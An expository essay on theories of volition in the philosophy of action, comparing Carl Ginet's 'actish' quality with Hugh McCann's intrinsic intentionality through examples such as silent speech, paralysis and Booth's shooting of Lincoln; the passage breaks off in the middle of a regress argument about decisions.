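# Volitions as simple mental acts: Ginet's "actish" quality and McCann's intrinsic intentionality

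## What a theory of volition is meant to explain

In the philosophy of action, a volition is a mental act of willing by which an agent sets about moving the body. On this view, someone who reaches for a glass wills the reach, and the willing makes the arm go out. Philosophers who believe in volitions use them to explain how what people do differs from what merely happens to them. From the 1970s onwards, the American philosophers Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann developed an unusual version of the idea. Both hold that every action is, or begins with, a mental act, and that this act counts as an action because of what it is in itself, not because of what caused it.

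A theory of volition is meant to explain what distinguishes actions from everything else in a person's life, which is easier to illustrate than to state. People act when they open a door, slice a melon, throw a ball or turn an image round in the mind, but not when they sneeze, faint, tremble or have thoughts they never asked for. In *On Action* (1990), Ginet starts from two lists of this kind and looks for the distinguishing feature, which he calls "the mark of action". Both lists can include mental and bodily examples: silently saying a word and throwing a ball are actions, while having a tune stuck in one's head and a reflex are not.

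### Raising an arm

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he asked what remains if one subtracts the arm's going up from a person's raising it. Something must be added because an arm can go up when nobody raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm goes up when someone tickles them. Early modern philosophers, including Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, commonly held that the difference is a desire or act of will that causes the movement.

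Wittgenstein does not accept that answer. A few remarks earlier he denies that "willing" is the name of an action, and says that a person who raises an arm voluntarily uses no instrument to make it move. He instead makes the modest claim that voluntary movement goes with an absence of surprise, since nobody who raises an arm thinks, "See, my arm is going up!"

Many of Wittgenstein's followers conclude that he never meant anyone to work out what is left when my arm's rising is subtracted from my raising it. Constantine Sandis (2015), in the talk *Wittgenstein & 'Friends' on Action and the Will*, called it absurd to ask how the two are related, but observed that philosophers on all sides keep answering. Volitionists say that willing is what remains, while anti-volitionists say that nothing does and point either to what caused the movement or to the circumstances around it.

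If Sandis is right, the volitionists Ginet and McCann have answered a bad question. But their reasons for answering it come from how ordinary actions seem to be built out of other actions, and don't depend on any particular reading of Wittgenstein.

### Basic action

John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln by shooting him. Booth shot him by pulling a trigger, and he pulled the trigger by moving a finger. Each "by" introduces something Booth did more directly. A basic action is the last action in such a chain, one the agent doesn't perform by means of any other action.

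The example comes from John Duncan's review of *The Works of Agency* (2002), McCann's collection of his papers on the subject. McCann counts the killing and the shooting as different actions, because Booth could have killed Lincoln in some other way and could have shot him without killing him. Donald Davidson, whose essays of the 1960s and 1970s shaped the modern debate, counts them as a single action that fits many descriptions. Unlike McCann, Davidson holds that the chain ends at the movement of the body, and that "the rest is up to nature".

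Will Small, in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, gives the usual reason for thinking that a chain of means must end in a basic action. Someone who had to take a further means before taking any means would never get started, so there must be some things a person can just do. Lavin, in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2013), argues that no good argument forces us to accept basic action, and that assuming it turns the agent into something like Marx's non-worker, who has the idea while others do the work. The agent starts the process and at best watches it finish. This objection should worry volitionists more than it worries Davidson, since they think the agent's basic action ends earlier, before the body moves. If Booth's basic action was a willing, then even the movement of his finger was something he set in motion.

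McCann nevertheless thinks the finger movement comes too late in the chain to be basic. If someone had bound Booth's trigger finger without his knowing, he would have strained to move it, the finger would have stayed put, and he would have noticed the exertion, which normally escapes attention because the movement follows at once. So one moves a finger by exerting oneself, and the exertion has a better claim to be basic. McCann then goes a step further back, to willing. Part of his evidence comes from people with paralysis. He argues that when a tester asks them to move a limb, they still do something, namely will, although no muscular exertion follows.

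In his encyclopedia article *Volition*, Ginet (2005) reaches the same conclusion using the example of opening a door. He divides the action into two parts: the person voluntarily pushes with the arm, and the pushing causes the door to open. The arm could have exerted exactly the same force on the door, through the same muscle contractions, without the person voluntarily pushing, so the arm's exerting force is only part of the pushing. Ginet takes the rest to be a mental act that causes the arm to exert the force.

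These arguments allow for a mental act at the start of the chain, but they do not prove that there is one. On Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele's rival account, a person whose finger is stuck does try to move it, but when a trying succeeds, it is the voluntary movement itself, with no mental first part that causes the rest. The door example shows that voluntary pushing involves more than an arm's pressing, but the difference could lie in how the pressing came about. A volitionist therefore has to show that willing occurs in the ordinary case, where nothing goes wrong, and that it is itself something the agent does.

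### Volition, content, phenomenal character and prior intention

A person pushing hard at a stuck window wills to push, and keeps willing, harder or more gently, as the frame begins to give. Ginet and McCann call this willing volition. It differs from wanting, because the same person may have wanted the window open all morning without yet doing anything about it.

Volitions have content, which is what a mental state or act is about or directed at. The belief that the shop shuts at six is about the shop's closing time, and the volition to push a window up is directed at an upward push. Ginet holds that a volition has its content intrinsically, not because of its effects. On this view, a volition has content even when its effects don't occur. For example, a patient who tries to lift an arm without knowing that it is paralysed has willed to lift that arm, even though it doesn't move and nothing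 in the outcome distinguishes this volition from one to clench a fist.

Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state or to undergo a mental event, such as having a toothache. Tasting a lemon and remembering the taste have the same object, but what they are like is clearly different. Ginet draws attention to a similar contrast in movement. A doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap and the lower leg jerks. Later the patient tries an unfamiliar dance step with the same leg. The patient feels the leg move both times, but only the dance step comes with a sense of making it move. Much of the dispute about Ginet's view is over whether that sense matters as much as he thinks.

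A person forms a prior intention before the act that carries it out. For example, someone torn between two places for next year's holiday might choose Daytona Beach and book a hotel. The intention settles where to go months before the journey, and the person bases further plans on it. A volition cannot be formed in advance and kept in this way. In one of Ginet's examples, a swimmer can decide all at once to swim another length, but has to will the strokes as they come.

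People also do a great deal without any prior intention, such as shifting in a chair or brushing away a fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers who share Ginet's general outlook allow that an agent may even start an action for no reason and without prior intent. The worry behind this is a regress. People often form intentions by deciding, and deciding looks like an action. If every action required a prior intention to perform it, every decision would need an earlier intention to make it, and the decision that formed that intention would need one as well.

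### In the causes or in the event

Some events belong to their kind because of how they came about. Reddened skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so skin reddened by a hot-water bottle is not sunburn, even if it looks and feels the same. Other events belong to their kind regardless of their cause, as a pain does whether it comes from a burn, a blow or a misfiring nerve.

On the causal theory of action, the most widely held view, behaviour is action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Action is then like sunburn, which is defined by its cause. Ginet and McCann think that basic actions are more like pains, and that what makes a volition an action is found in the volition itself rather than in its history.

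On Ginet and McCann's view of basic action, a volition is the first thing an agent does, so no earlier action can be what makes it an action. Desires and intentions, which are not actions, might make it one by causing it. Timothy O'Connor holds instead that the agent, an enduring person rather than an event, causes the first event in an action. Ginet and McCann reject both proposals, so they look to the volition's own nature for what makes it an action.

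Philosophers call Ginet's and McCann's accounts noncausal, but both men think that volitions have effects, since willing is how a person gets the body to exert force. They deny that a volition needs a certain kind of cause to be an action or to be done for a reason, which is compatible with volitions having causes.

Ginet set out his view in a 1986 paper, "Voluntary Exertion of the Body", developed it in *On Action*, and defended it against O'Connor's rival theory in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency* (Ginet, 1997). He takes the mark of action to be an experienced quality he calls "actish", meaning that the mental event seems to its subject as if the subject makes it happen. McCann's main early statement is "Volition and Basic Action", from 1974. "Intrinsic Intentionality" followed in 1986, and McCann (1998) collected essays from twenty-five years in *The Works of Agency*. For McCann,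 the mark is that willing is by its own nature something the agent means to do. Ginet describes McCann's account of bodily action as "nearly the same" as his own. That is a fair description of how they think willing fits into moving one's arm, but they disagree about what makes the willing itself an action, so an objection to one view on that question need not apply to the other.

### Action and free action

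Both philosophers also have a theory of free will, which readers easily confuse with their theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* presents their theories as the most fully developed noncausal theories of free will. Ginet and McCann are both incompatibilists, which means they hold that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Both also believe that people sometimes act freely.

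Whether an event is an action is a separate question from whether it is a free action. Suppose determinism is true and earlier events made it inevitable that a woman would open a door this morning. An incompatibilist will say that she did not open it freely. But she still opened it, which is different from the wind blowing it open or her stumbling against it. A theory of action has to account for that difference whether or not determinism is true.

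Ginet separates the question of what makes an event an action from the question of what makes it free. In a passage that the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he holds that the actish quality is enough to make a simple mental event an action, and that an event can have this quality whether or not earlier events necessitated it. Freedom requires a further condition, which Ginet's 1997 paper adds under the name "simple indeterminism". On this view, the subject determines a simple mental event if the event has the actish quality and nothing earlier determined it. So an actish event that the past made inevitable would be an action, but not a free one.

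McCann also defends his theory of volition and his view of freedom in separate parts of *The Works of Agency*, though he separates them less cleanly than Ginet does. He describes every basic action as intrinsically intentional and as a spontaneous and creative undertaking by the agent, and spontaneity is close to what many people mean by freedom. Someone who doubts that humans have such spontaneity will find it harder to keep McCann's account of action than Ginet's.

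A theory of freedom depends on a theory of action, since explaining what makes an action free requires explaining what an action is. But Ginet's account of action does not depend on a theory of freedom, so a reader who thinks that free will is compatible with determinism, or that nobody has free will, can still accept it.

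## Ginet: a simple mental act with an actish quality

### Saying a word silently

Ginet's best evidence for the actish quality is the act of saying a word silently to oneself, which involves no bodily movement. Suppose a woman reads the date of an appointment and silently says "Thursday" to fix it in her mind. An hour later, while she is washing up, the word comes into her head unbidden. The word and the inner voice are the same both times, and nobody watching her could detect either event, but only the first is something she does rather than something that happens to her.

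Silent speech is common, and people tend to describe it as something they do. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) draws on studies in which people described their inner experience at randomly chosen moments. Many of these moments, though not all, included inner speaking. People most often experienced it as speaking in their own voice, with its natural intonation, but without making any sound. This suggests that Ginet's example isn't rare or peculiar, but it doesn't prove that silent speech has an actish quality, since people might call it speaking for other reasons.

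In *On Action*, Ginet asks how the two kinds of event differ. When someone opens a door, part of the answer is the action's structure, because the person does one thing and that causes another. Silently saying a word doesn't seem to divide up in this way. When someone says a word in her mind, her saying it is the word's occurring in the way it does, not the result of some earlier mental act that makes the word appear.

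Brian O'Shaughnessy, another philosopher of the will, noticed that only some mental actions are like this. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mental Actions*, he contrasts talking to oneself with trying to remember a name. Someone who tries to remember a name and succeeds goes through two events, since the trying presumably causes the remembering. But when people talk to themselves silently or imagine raising an arm, O'Shaughnessy finds that the willing is the acting, not a separate event that produces it.

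Ginet calls a mental event such as silently saying "Thursday" causally simple, meaning that it doesn't consist of one mental event causing others. Saying the word silently may still involve a long series of events among nerve cells, and something outside the mental event may have caused it.

If silent speech is causally simple, acting cannot always consist in causing something, because silently saying a word is an action but has no part that the speaker causes by means of another part. Ginet thinks this holds whether the supposed cause is an earlier event or the agent herself. Either way, the action would have to consist of a cause, an effect and a relation between them, and he thinks silently saying "Thursday" is too simple for that.

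Ginet concludes that the two occurrences of the word differ in themselves, because the word the woman says has an experienced quality that the unbidden word lacks. This quality belongs to the way the word occurs, much as loudness belongs to a sound. It isn't a second event that precedes or accompanies the word. He finds the same quality in forming a mental image and in willing to exert force with part of the body.

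This gives Ginet his criterion, stated in the passage from his 1997 paper quoted on The Information Philosopher, that a simple mental event is an action if and only if it has the actish quality. The quality is sufficient, so the event needs no particular history or effects. It is also necessary, so a simple mental event that lacks it is not an action. For example, a man stuck on a crossword clue puts the paper down, and ten minutes later the answer pops into his head. The answer's arrival is not something he did, even though he wanted it and his wanting it may well have helped to bring it about.

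The crossword case shows why Ginet doubts that an event's causes make it an action. The man's desire helped to cause a mental event that wasn't an action. A defender of the causal theory will answer that the desire didn't cause the event in the right way. The man wanted an answer but didn't intend to think of that very word, whereas the woman intended to say "Thursday" and her intention guided what she said. This reply is reasonable, but it fits some cases of silent speech better than others. Someone who just misses a bus and silently says "Shucks!" (Ginet's example) hasn't planned to say it. The causal theorist then has to suppose that an intention arose with the word or an instant before it. Ginet needs only what the speaker can tell at the time, that she said the word and it didn't just come to mind.

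The speaker can tell doing from undergoing, but that doesn't show that Ginet is right. The actish quality might only be a reliable sign that an intention caused the word, in which case the intention would make it an action. Still, the causal theory is weakest in the case of silent speech, because the difference between doing and undergoing is as plain as ever even though there are no muscles, movement or outward result to think about.

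### "As if I make it happen"

Ginet finds the actish quality easy to recognise but hard to describe. He can only say that when he wills something or silently says a word, it is as if he makes the event occur, just when and as it does. He takes this language from agent-causal theories such as O'Connor's, on which the person causes the first event in an action, but he calls his own use of it "radically qualified by 'as if'". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people cannot be agent-causes of what they do.

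People often describe an experience by comparing it to something that isn't happening. They call some pains stabbing because they feel as if a blade were going in, though they know there is no blade. The comparison identifies the pain without making any claim about its cause, and nobody would call the pain an illusion because there is no blade. Ginet uses "as if I make it happen" in the same way. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his wording as metaphorical.

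Other philosophers who believe in an experience of acting interpret it more literally. Clarke cites several of them in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*. Terry Horgan holds that the experience presents a person's behaviour as caused by that person, and Martine Nida-Rümelin wrote in 2007 that people experience themselves as "the cause or a cause of what happens". On this reading, the experience can misrepresent the world. Nida-Rümelin thinks we should be reluctant to accept a theory on which people are always deeply mistaken about their own activity.

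If Ginet took the experience literally, as one of agent-causation, he would have to accept that every action comes with a false impression of what is going on, because he thinks that every basic action has the actish quality and that nobody ever agent-causes anything. The "as if" lets him say that the experience is real and misleads nobody.

The actish quality isn't the belief that one is acting, either. A philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody ever makes anything happen will still silently say words, and saying them will feel the same as before. If the quality were this belief, Ginet would be defining an action as whatever its subject takes to be an action, and we would need to know what an action is to understand his definition.

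The comparison with pain is weak because we know what a real stabbing is, whereas if agent causation is impossible, there is no real case to compare the experience with. The description can then only remind people of a quality they have already noticed. Even philosophers who don't doubt the experience have trouble describing it. Clarke notes that by 2018 Nida-Rümelin had backed away from the claim that people experience their behaviour as caused by them, while still maintaining that they experience it as brought about by them.

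### The two parts of voluntary exertion

If silent speech is an action, a person could in principle use it to act on the world without using a muscle. Ginet (1986), in *Voluntary Exertion of the Body*, imagines someone whose brain is wired to a door so that silently saying "Open sesame!" opens it. Something like this already happens when people arouse themselves sexually by forming mental images. So volition is only one kind of simple mental act, and other kinds can affect the body too. Ginet gives volition most of his attention because, as he puts it in a chapter of *On Action* also titled *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* (1990), voluntary exertions and the things people do by means of them make up most of the actions we have occasion to consider.

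Ginet uses "voluntary" to mean only the opposite of "involuntary". A voluntary exertion occurs in the familiar way that exertions do when people experience them as directly under their control. It doesn't have to be free, thought about beforehand, or even intentional.

In *Volition*, Ginet divides the ordinary experience of bodily exertion into two parts. When a man thrusts his arm upwards, the perceptual part is his feeling of the arm exerting force. He feels this directly, from the inside, even with his eyes shut and without touching the arm with his other hand. The other part, the volition, is nonperceptual and makes the exertion seem to be his doing.

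Ginet argues that the two parts are distinct because each could occur without the other. The man could feel his arm thrust upwards exactly as when he thrusts it himself, yet experience this as something that just happens to him. It could also seem to him that he is thrusting the arm upwards while he feels nothing happen, as if the arm were paralysed and numb.

Ginet says that both experiences occasionally occur, and he describes how an experimenter could produce each one. To produce willing without feeling, the experimenter would block the nerve signals that tell a person what their arm is doing, but not the signals that make it move. To produce feeling without willing, the experimenter would give someone who isn't trying to do anything the signals that normally arrive when that person thrusts an arm upwards.

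Willing without feeling is the more important case for Ginet. The passive thrust shows that feeling one's muscles work isn't enough to make an exertion seem voluntary, but it doesn't rule out that voluntariness is just a special way in which muscular effort feels. The numb arm does rule this out, because the man has no feeling of muscular effort, yet he still seems to be doing something with the arm. Ginet thinks that people rarely notice this part of their experience because it is almost always there, and that it would be "more conspicuous by its absence than it is by its presence".

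### Steering the arm

Ginet thinks that a volition is part of the experience of exerting the arm and lasts as long as the voluntary exertion does. It causes the arm to exert force throughout the movement. He rejects the picture, suggested by the word "volition", of a mental push that comes first and only sets the arm going.

He compares willing to steering a car with a wheel. The driver has to keep adjusting the wheel, and how far the car turns at any moment depends on what the driver is doing at that moment. If the car had buttons instead, the driver would press one to turn left at the next corner or another to park, and the car would carry out the manoeuvre. Willing is like using the wheel, so the swimmer has to will each stroke as it comes.

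Ginet thinks that even practised movements involve volition, such as when a pianist seems to start a familiar scale and let it run. He accepts that there may be mental triggers for sequences like this, but he doesn't think that they are volitions. If something in the pianist's mind triggers the scale, then willing the fingers to press is part of what it triggers.

Intentions contain the plan for an action, while volitions, in Ginet's words, "do not plan ahead, not even a little bit". For example, someone pouring milk intends to fill the jug, and wills slightly more or less tilt from moment to moment in light of that intention and how full the jug looks.

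A volition concerns only the immediate present, and movement takes time, so strictly speaking a person wills to exert force now, not to move. In Jennifer Hornsby's theory of action, "tryings" play much the same role as Ginet's volitions, but a trying can be directed at a whole sequence of exertions or at a result such as opening a door. Ginet assigns both to intention.

### What a volition is directed at

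Ginet gives this formula for the content of a volition at a given moment: I will that this willing cause part B to exert force F in direction D. B is a body part, such as the right hand. F and D are ranges, because nobody wills an exact force or direction.

Lifting a cup shows how the formula works. A full 350-gram cup of tea weighs about 3.4 newtons, so the hand has to pull upwards with slightly more force than that to lift it off the table. As the drinker lifts the cup, the volition might change as follows.

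| Stage of the lift | Part B | Force F | Direction D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup leaves the table | right hand | 3.6 to 4.2 newtons | within 10 degrees of straight up |
| The cup rises at a steady speed | right hand | 3.3 to 3.5 newtons | within 10 degrees of straight up |
| The cup slows down near the mouth | right hand | 3.0 to 3.3 newtons | up, leaning 10 to 20 degrees towards the face |

Suppose a sensor in the handle records 3.9 newtons at 4 degrees from vertical as the cup leaves the table. Both figures fall within the ranges, so the hand is doing what the drinker wills. A force of 3.7 newtons at 8 degrees would have fitted the same volition equally well, but a force of 5 newtons would not. The intention, to have a drink of tea, is the same in all three rows.

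Ginet thinks that getting better control of one's body consists at least partly in narrowing these ranges. A child lifting the same cup might be able to will nothing more exact than a force between 3 and 6 newtons, roughly upwards, and so might spill the tea. A surgeon learns to will forces within very narrow limits.

Suppose that someone has glued the cup to the table. The drinker's hand pulls upwards with 3.9 newtons and the cup stays where it is. The intention to lift the cup has failed, but the volition has fully succeeded, because the hand exerted the force the drinker willed.

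The words "this willing" make the formula refer to itself. Ginet includes them because he thinks a person who wills to push with an arm wills that the willing itself should make the arm push, not merely that the arm should push. If electrodes in the drinker's forearm contracted the muscles a moment before the drinker's own nerve signals arrived, the hand could still pull upwards with 3.9 newtons. The part of the body, the force and the direction would all match what the drinker willed, but the volition would be unfulfilled because the willing didn't cause the pull.

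This kind of self-reference is not paradoxical. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is about itself, and anyone can verify it by counting. Similarly, we can check whether a particular willing caused a particular pull.

The word "cause" in the formula is consistent with Ginet's noncausal account of action, because it refers to the willing's effect on the hand, not to anything earlier causing the willing.

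A more serious worry is that the formula is too elaborate. People don't think in newtons when they drink tea, and a baby who grabs a rattle surely has no thought about its own willing. Ginet can easily answer the point about newtons, since they are only our measure of differences the drinker can recognize from the inside, such as the difference between a gentle pull and a hard one. The baby is a harder case for him. He offers the formula as a way he could express the content of his own volition, so he doesn't have to say that the baby could express it too. But he does have to say that the baby's volition is in some way directed at itself, and it isn't obvious what in the baby's mind would make that so.

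### An arm that only seems paralysed

Ginet uses an example to show that willing is different from wanting, intending and deciding. A man is sure that his arm is paralysed. Curious what it is like to will something without effect, he tries to push upwards with the arm. He doesn't want the arm to push, and he doesn't intend it to, since he is certain that it can't. But he is wrong about the paralysis, and the arm goes up.

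Ginet concludes that the man exerted his arm voluntarily but not intentionally. The exertion was voluntary because the man's willing caused it in the ordinary way, but it was unintentional because he did not mean to exert the arm. He did mean to try, and on Ginet's view the trying is the volition, so the volition was intentional.

If this description is right, a volition to push can occur without any desire or intention to push. That would rule out several older uses of the word. Alvin Goldman used "volition" for a kind of desire, and Wilfrid Sellars used it for an intention or decision to act. John Searle gives a similar role to what he calls an intention in action, the first part of an action. Ginet objects that willing is something people do, unlike desiring or intending. Deciding is also something people do, but deciding to push means forming an intention to push, and the man in the example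 had no such intention.

The case is less decisive than Ginet suggests, because it assumes that the man can't intend to push if he is sure he won't succeed. Hornsby holds that trying to do something implies intending or desiring it, and McCann holds that willing an exertion entails intending it. They could say that the man does intend to push, for the length of the experiment, although he expects to fail. Similarly, if a prisoner is certain that her cell door is locked but pulls the handle anyway, some people would say that she intends to open it, and others that she intends only to try. Ginet needs the second description to be right, and he calls his disagreement with McCann on this point minor.

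### From willing to voting

So far the actish quality accounts only for simple mental acts, but most of what we call actions are much larger. People open doors, vote and start wars. In *On Action*, Ginet extends his account to these with a definition in two clauses. Leaving out some technicalities, a phrase such as "Sue's raising her arm at noon" picks out an action if and only if one of the following holds:

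1. It picks out a simple mental event that has the actish quality.
2. Sue did what the phrase describes *by* doing something else, and that something else was an action.

Ginet adds a provision for actions made up of several others, such as typing a five-letter word one letter at a time. The second clause also covers descriptions that add the circumstances of an action, such as "raising her hand just after the chair asked for those opposed".

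Suppose Sue votes against a proposal at a meeting by raising her hand just after the chair has said "And those opposed?" She raises her hand by exerting force with her arm, and she exerts that force by willing to do so. She doesn't will by doing anything else, but her willing has the actish quality, so it counts as an action under the first clause of the definition. The exertion, the raising and the vote then count in turn as actions under the second clause. By contrast, if a man wakes a baby by sneezing, waking the baby isn't an action of his, because the sneeze isn't a simple mental event with the actish quality and he didn't sneeze by doing anything else.

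Ginet thinks of the larger actions as layered. When Sue opens a door, her willing is at the centre, her arm's exerting force is the next layer, and the door's opening is the outermost. Her vote also has layers of circumstance, including the chair's question and the convention that a raised hand at that point counts as a vote against.

One objection is that the definition gives two unrelated accounts of what makes something an action. Willing is an action because of how it feels. Opening a door has no actish feel beyond that of the willing inside it, so it must be an action for some other reason. It is then unclear why we should call both of them actions. A critic could say that only the willings are real actions, and that the door's opening is just something that happens as a result.

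Ginet answers that an action, together with its results and circumstances, can form a significant whole that the agent made exist. Sue could have intended to make that whole exist, even if she had no such intention. Each part of it that isn't an action of hers is either something she caused or something already in place that her action completed, so we can think of the whole as what Sue contributed to the world as an agent. He also points out that if Sue did one thing by doing another, and the second was an action, then so was the first.

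This answer works best when the agent caused all the other parts. It is natural to say that Sue contributed the opening of the door, but less natural to say that an agent contributed a whole that includes things that were there already. Ginet often allows an action to include such things. He holds that if a woman jumps further this morning than she ever has before, her doing so includes all her previous jumps. By the same reasoning, a swimmer who breaks a world record performs an action that includes other people's swims, some of which may have taken place before she was born. Although she contributed her own swim to the world, she can hardly be said to have contributed the others.

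Some people also understand "by" differently from Ginet. Suppose a man shifting in his cinema seat kicks the seat in front. The couple sitting there have been quarrelling for months, and the kick is the last straw that leads them to divorce. He caused the divorce by kicking the seat, so Ginet's definition makes causing the divorce one of his actions, though an unintentional one. Some people will think that it was only something that happened because of him.

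Ginet could avoid the objection by counting actions as Davidson does, so that the willing is the single action that all the descriptions fit. Every action would then have the actish quality. But a killing could also end before the victim died, which is awkward. Booth shot Lincoln on the evening of 14 April 1865, and Lincoln died the next morning. If Booth's killing of Lincoln was only his willing to move a finger, it ended several hours before Lincoln died. On Ginet's layered view, the killing lasts until the death, which is closer to what most people would say.

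The objection doesn't affect what Ginet says about willing or silent speech, but it limits what he can claim for the actish quality. That quality marks where an action begins but doesn't explain how far the action extends into the world. Ginet needs "by" to explain that, and his account of "by" would be easier to accept if he counted only what the agent caused, not what was already there, as part of the action.

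### Why willing needs no further willing

The second clause of the definition traces each action back to another action, so the tracing has to stop somewhere. Gilbert Ryle, the best-known twentieth-century critic of volitions, argued that it never does. If moving an arm is voluntary only because an act of willing causes it, then the willing, which is also supposed to be something the person does, should need another act of willing to cause it. That second act would need a third, and so on without end, and nobody would ever move an arm.

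Ginet's reply begins with silent speech. The woman who silently says "Thursday" doesn't have to will to say it first. Her saying it already has the quality that makes it an action, so at least one kind of action doesn't have to be willed. If saying a word silently can be like this, so can willing to push with an arm.

On Ginet's view, every willing has the actish quality, so nothing has to be added to make it an action. An arm can exert force without anyone's doing anything, as it does in a spasm, so something has to be added before the force is part of an action. Ginet's view therefore conflicts with the assumption in Ryle's argument that whatever makes an arm's movement voluntary must also make the willing voluntary.

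Someone may still ask how a person makes the willing occur, if not by another act. Ginet answers that people make their own free simple acts occur by being the subject of those acts, the one whose acts they are. This answers Ryle, because being the subject of an act isn't a further act, though whether it amounts to control is a separate dispute.

The reply doesn't show that Ginet is right about what makes willing an action. A causal theorist can stop the regress equally well by saying an intention causes the willing, because having an intention isn't something one does and so needs no willing either. Ginet's way of stopping it depends entirely on the actish quality making an event an action, even when a scientist produces that event by stimulating someone's brain.

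People can decide to will something, as the man with the apparently paralysed arm does when he decides to try to push. But on Ginet's view the decision doesn't make his trying an action, and he would still have acted if he had tried on impulse, without first deciding to.

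## McCann: an act that is intentional by its own nature

### From the arm back to the will

Ginet treats Ryle's regress as an objection to answer, but McCann uses a regress to argue for volitions. In his 1974 paper "Volition and Basic Action", he argues that the basic action can't be anything the body does. In Duncan's summary, anyone who takes movements or exertions as basic faces an infinite regress. Only willing, which McCann considers a kind of thought, avoids the regress.

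Suppose a woman raises her hand to stop a bus. Something has to make the hand's movement her doing. A natural answer is that she caused it by tensing the muscles of her arm and shoulder, but muscles also tense in a cramp, so something has to make the tensing her doing as well. Perhaps she caused the tensing by sending a signal down a nerve, but the same question arises about the signal, since nerves also fire without anyone's doing anything. However far back into the body we trace the movement, we find only events that could have happened without her doing anything.

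McCann concludes that the series has to end in a different kind of action, one that contains no event that could have happened without the agent's doing it. He holds that willing is such an action. If we take away the woman's doing from the raising of her hand, a movement is left over, but nothing is left if we take it away from her willing.

Calling willing a thought doesn't show that it is an act, though. A tune stuck in someone's head is a thought in the broad sense, and so is a recurring worry, but neither is something the person does. If a volition could also come unbidden, we could ask what makes it an act, just as we asked about the movements of the hand and the muscles. McCann therefore has to explain why a volition can't occur this way, and his answer is intrinsic intentionality.

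Causal theorists can stop this regress as easily as they can stop Ryle's, because the woman's wanting to stop the bus isn't an action. So the regress is a problem for philosophers who look for the basic action in muscles or nerves, but McCann needs a different argument against causal theorists.

### When nothing moves

The regress argument shows at most that willing must exist, whereas cases of paralysis seem to let us observe it on its own. *Trying and mental causation* describes people who have recently lost a limb, or the use of one, and insist that they are moving it. When told that it never moved, they reply that they at least tried.

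George, in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*, describes a famous experiment that William James reported. The experimenter blindfolded a man, anaesthetised one of his arms and fastened it in place. He asked the man, who didn't know the arm was fastened, to raise it over his head. The man thought he had done so, and when the blindfold came off, he was very surprised to see his arm still on the table.

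George argues that James's subject did perform an action, although he was wrong about which one. He was aware of having done something. He did it because the experimenter asked, so he did it intentionally, and he had control over it, since he could have refused. George adds that it would be artificial to suppose that this kind of action exists only in injured or paralysed people and disappears when they recover. If James's subject performed it, so does anyone who raises an arm in the ordinary way.

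The experiment may not separate willing from muscular exertion. If the anaesthetic only removed the feeling from the man's arm, his muscles may still have pulled against the fastening. He would then have exerted his arm without moving it. A philosopher who takes exertion as basic could accept everything George says about him, so McCann needs cases in which people's muscles don't contract at all.

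In *Trying, Paralysis, and Volition*, McCann (1975) complains that philosophers had argued in the abstract about whether a paralysed person could try to move, with almost no attention to actual cases. He holds that trying is generally present when people move intentionally, and that it has much the same features in paralysis as in undisputed cases. A man with a paralysed arm can try to move it when his doctor asks, try harder, and give up, just as he can with a jammed window. McCann concludes that such attempts are good evidence that acts of volition typically occur when people move their bodies. They also help to answer the common complaint that philosophers invented volitions, since patients and doctors talk about trying without any theory to defend.

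In *Action and Trying*, McGinn uses paralysis to challenge Davidson's remark that the rest is up to nature. A patient may try to move an arm for the physiotherapist and fail because the body doesn't respond. The body is part of nature too, so McGinn asks whether it would be more accurate to say that we never do more than try.

Timothy Cleveland thinks these arguments infer too much from the word "try". Older volitionists such as H. A. Prichard held that all anyone does is will, and they relied on introspection to show it. Cleveland calls their successors "new-wave" volitionists because they argue from the ordinary concept of trying instead. In *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), Cleveland proposes that trying to move and moving are both physical movements that the agent performs, with no volition behind them. This is plausible when someone raises an arm without difficulty, but it is harder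 to apply to a paralysed arm, where there is no movement to identify with the trying.

Cleveland's side could say that a failed attempt is a different sort of event from a successful one, even if the person can't tell them apart. Philosophers of perception have a similar dispute about hallucination. A traveller who hallucinates an oasis may be unable to distinguish this from seeing one, but some philosophers deny that the same inner event occurs in both cases. George's point about recovery counts against this reply but doesn't refute it. It would be strange if a patient who tries every morning for a month did one kind of thing on the last day of paralysis and a different kind on the first day of recovery.

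Medical evidence can show that something happens in such patients, but it is less useful for showing that they do something. In *Perceived Intention*, Huys and Haggard describe a woman who perceived her intention to move as movement, although she was paralysed and remained aware of this. What she perceived didn't depend on her limb moving. But they call it an intention, and having an intention isn't an action. George noticed about James's subject that such patients can do what the doctor asks or refuse, which is better evidence that they act.

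### Meaning to decide

If paralysed people do will, we still need to know what makes their willing an action. McCann (1986), in *Intrinsic intentionality*, thinks that willing and deciding are intentional in themselves. In his view, most philosophers wrongly explain why an act is intentional by its relation to something earlier in the agent's mind. Some say that people act intentionally when their desires and beliefs cause them to behave in a suitable way. Others add separate states of intending, which people form by reasoning about what to do.

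Deciding is the easier of the two to examine. Suppose a nurse is offered a job in Leeds and, after thinking about it for a week, decides to take it. She couldn't have decided this by accident, though she could have accepted the job by accident, by clicking the wrong button on the hospital's website. Whatever her reasons were, and however much she regrets it later, she meant to decide as she did.

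*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) sets out Alfred Mele's widely adopted view. On this view, the nurse's decision was intentional partly because she already intended to decide what to do, and this intention helped to cause the decision. But the intention was open-ended and would have fitted a decision to turn the job down equally well. It can explain why she made up her mind that evening instead of putting it off, but not why she meant to decide to *take* the job. Shepherd makes a similar point about Harry Truman, who had no definite idea of what he would decide before he decided to drop atomic bombs on Japan.

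A defender of prior intentions could make the earlier intention more specific. Perhaps the nurse meant to decide in favour of Leeds because she already intended to decide in favour of Leeds. But this leads to a regress:

1. Her decision to take the job was intentional because she intended to decide to take it.
2. She formed that intention by deciding to decide to take the job.
3. This earlier decision was intentional too, so she must have intended to decide to decide to take the job.
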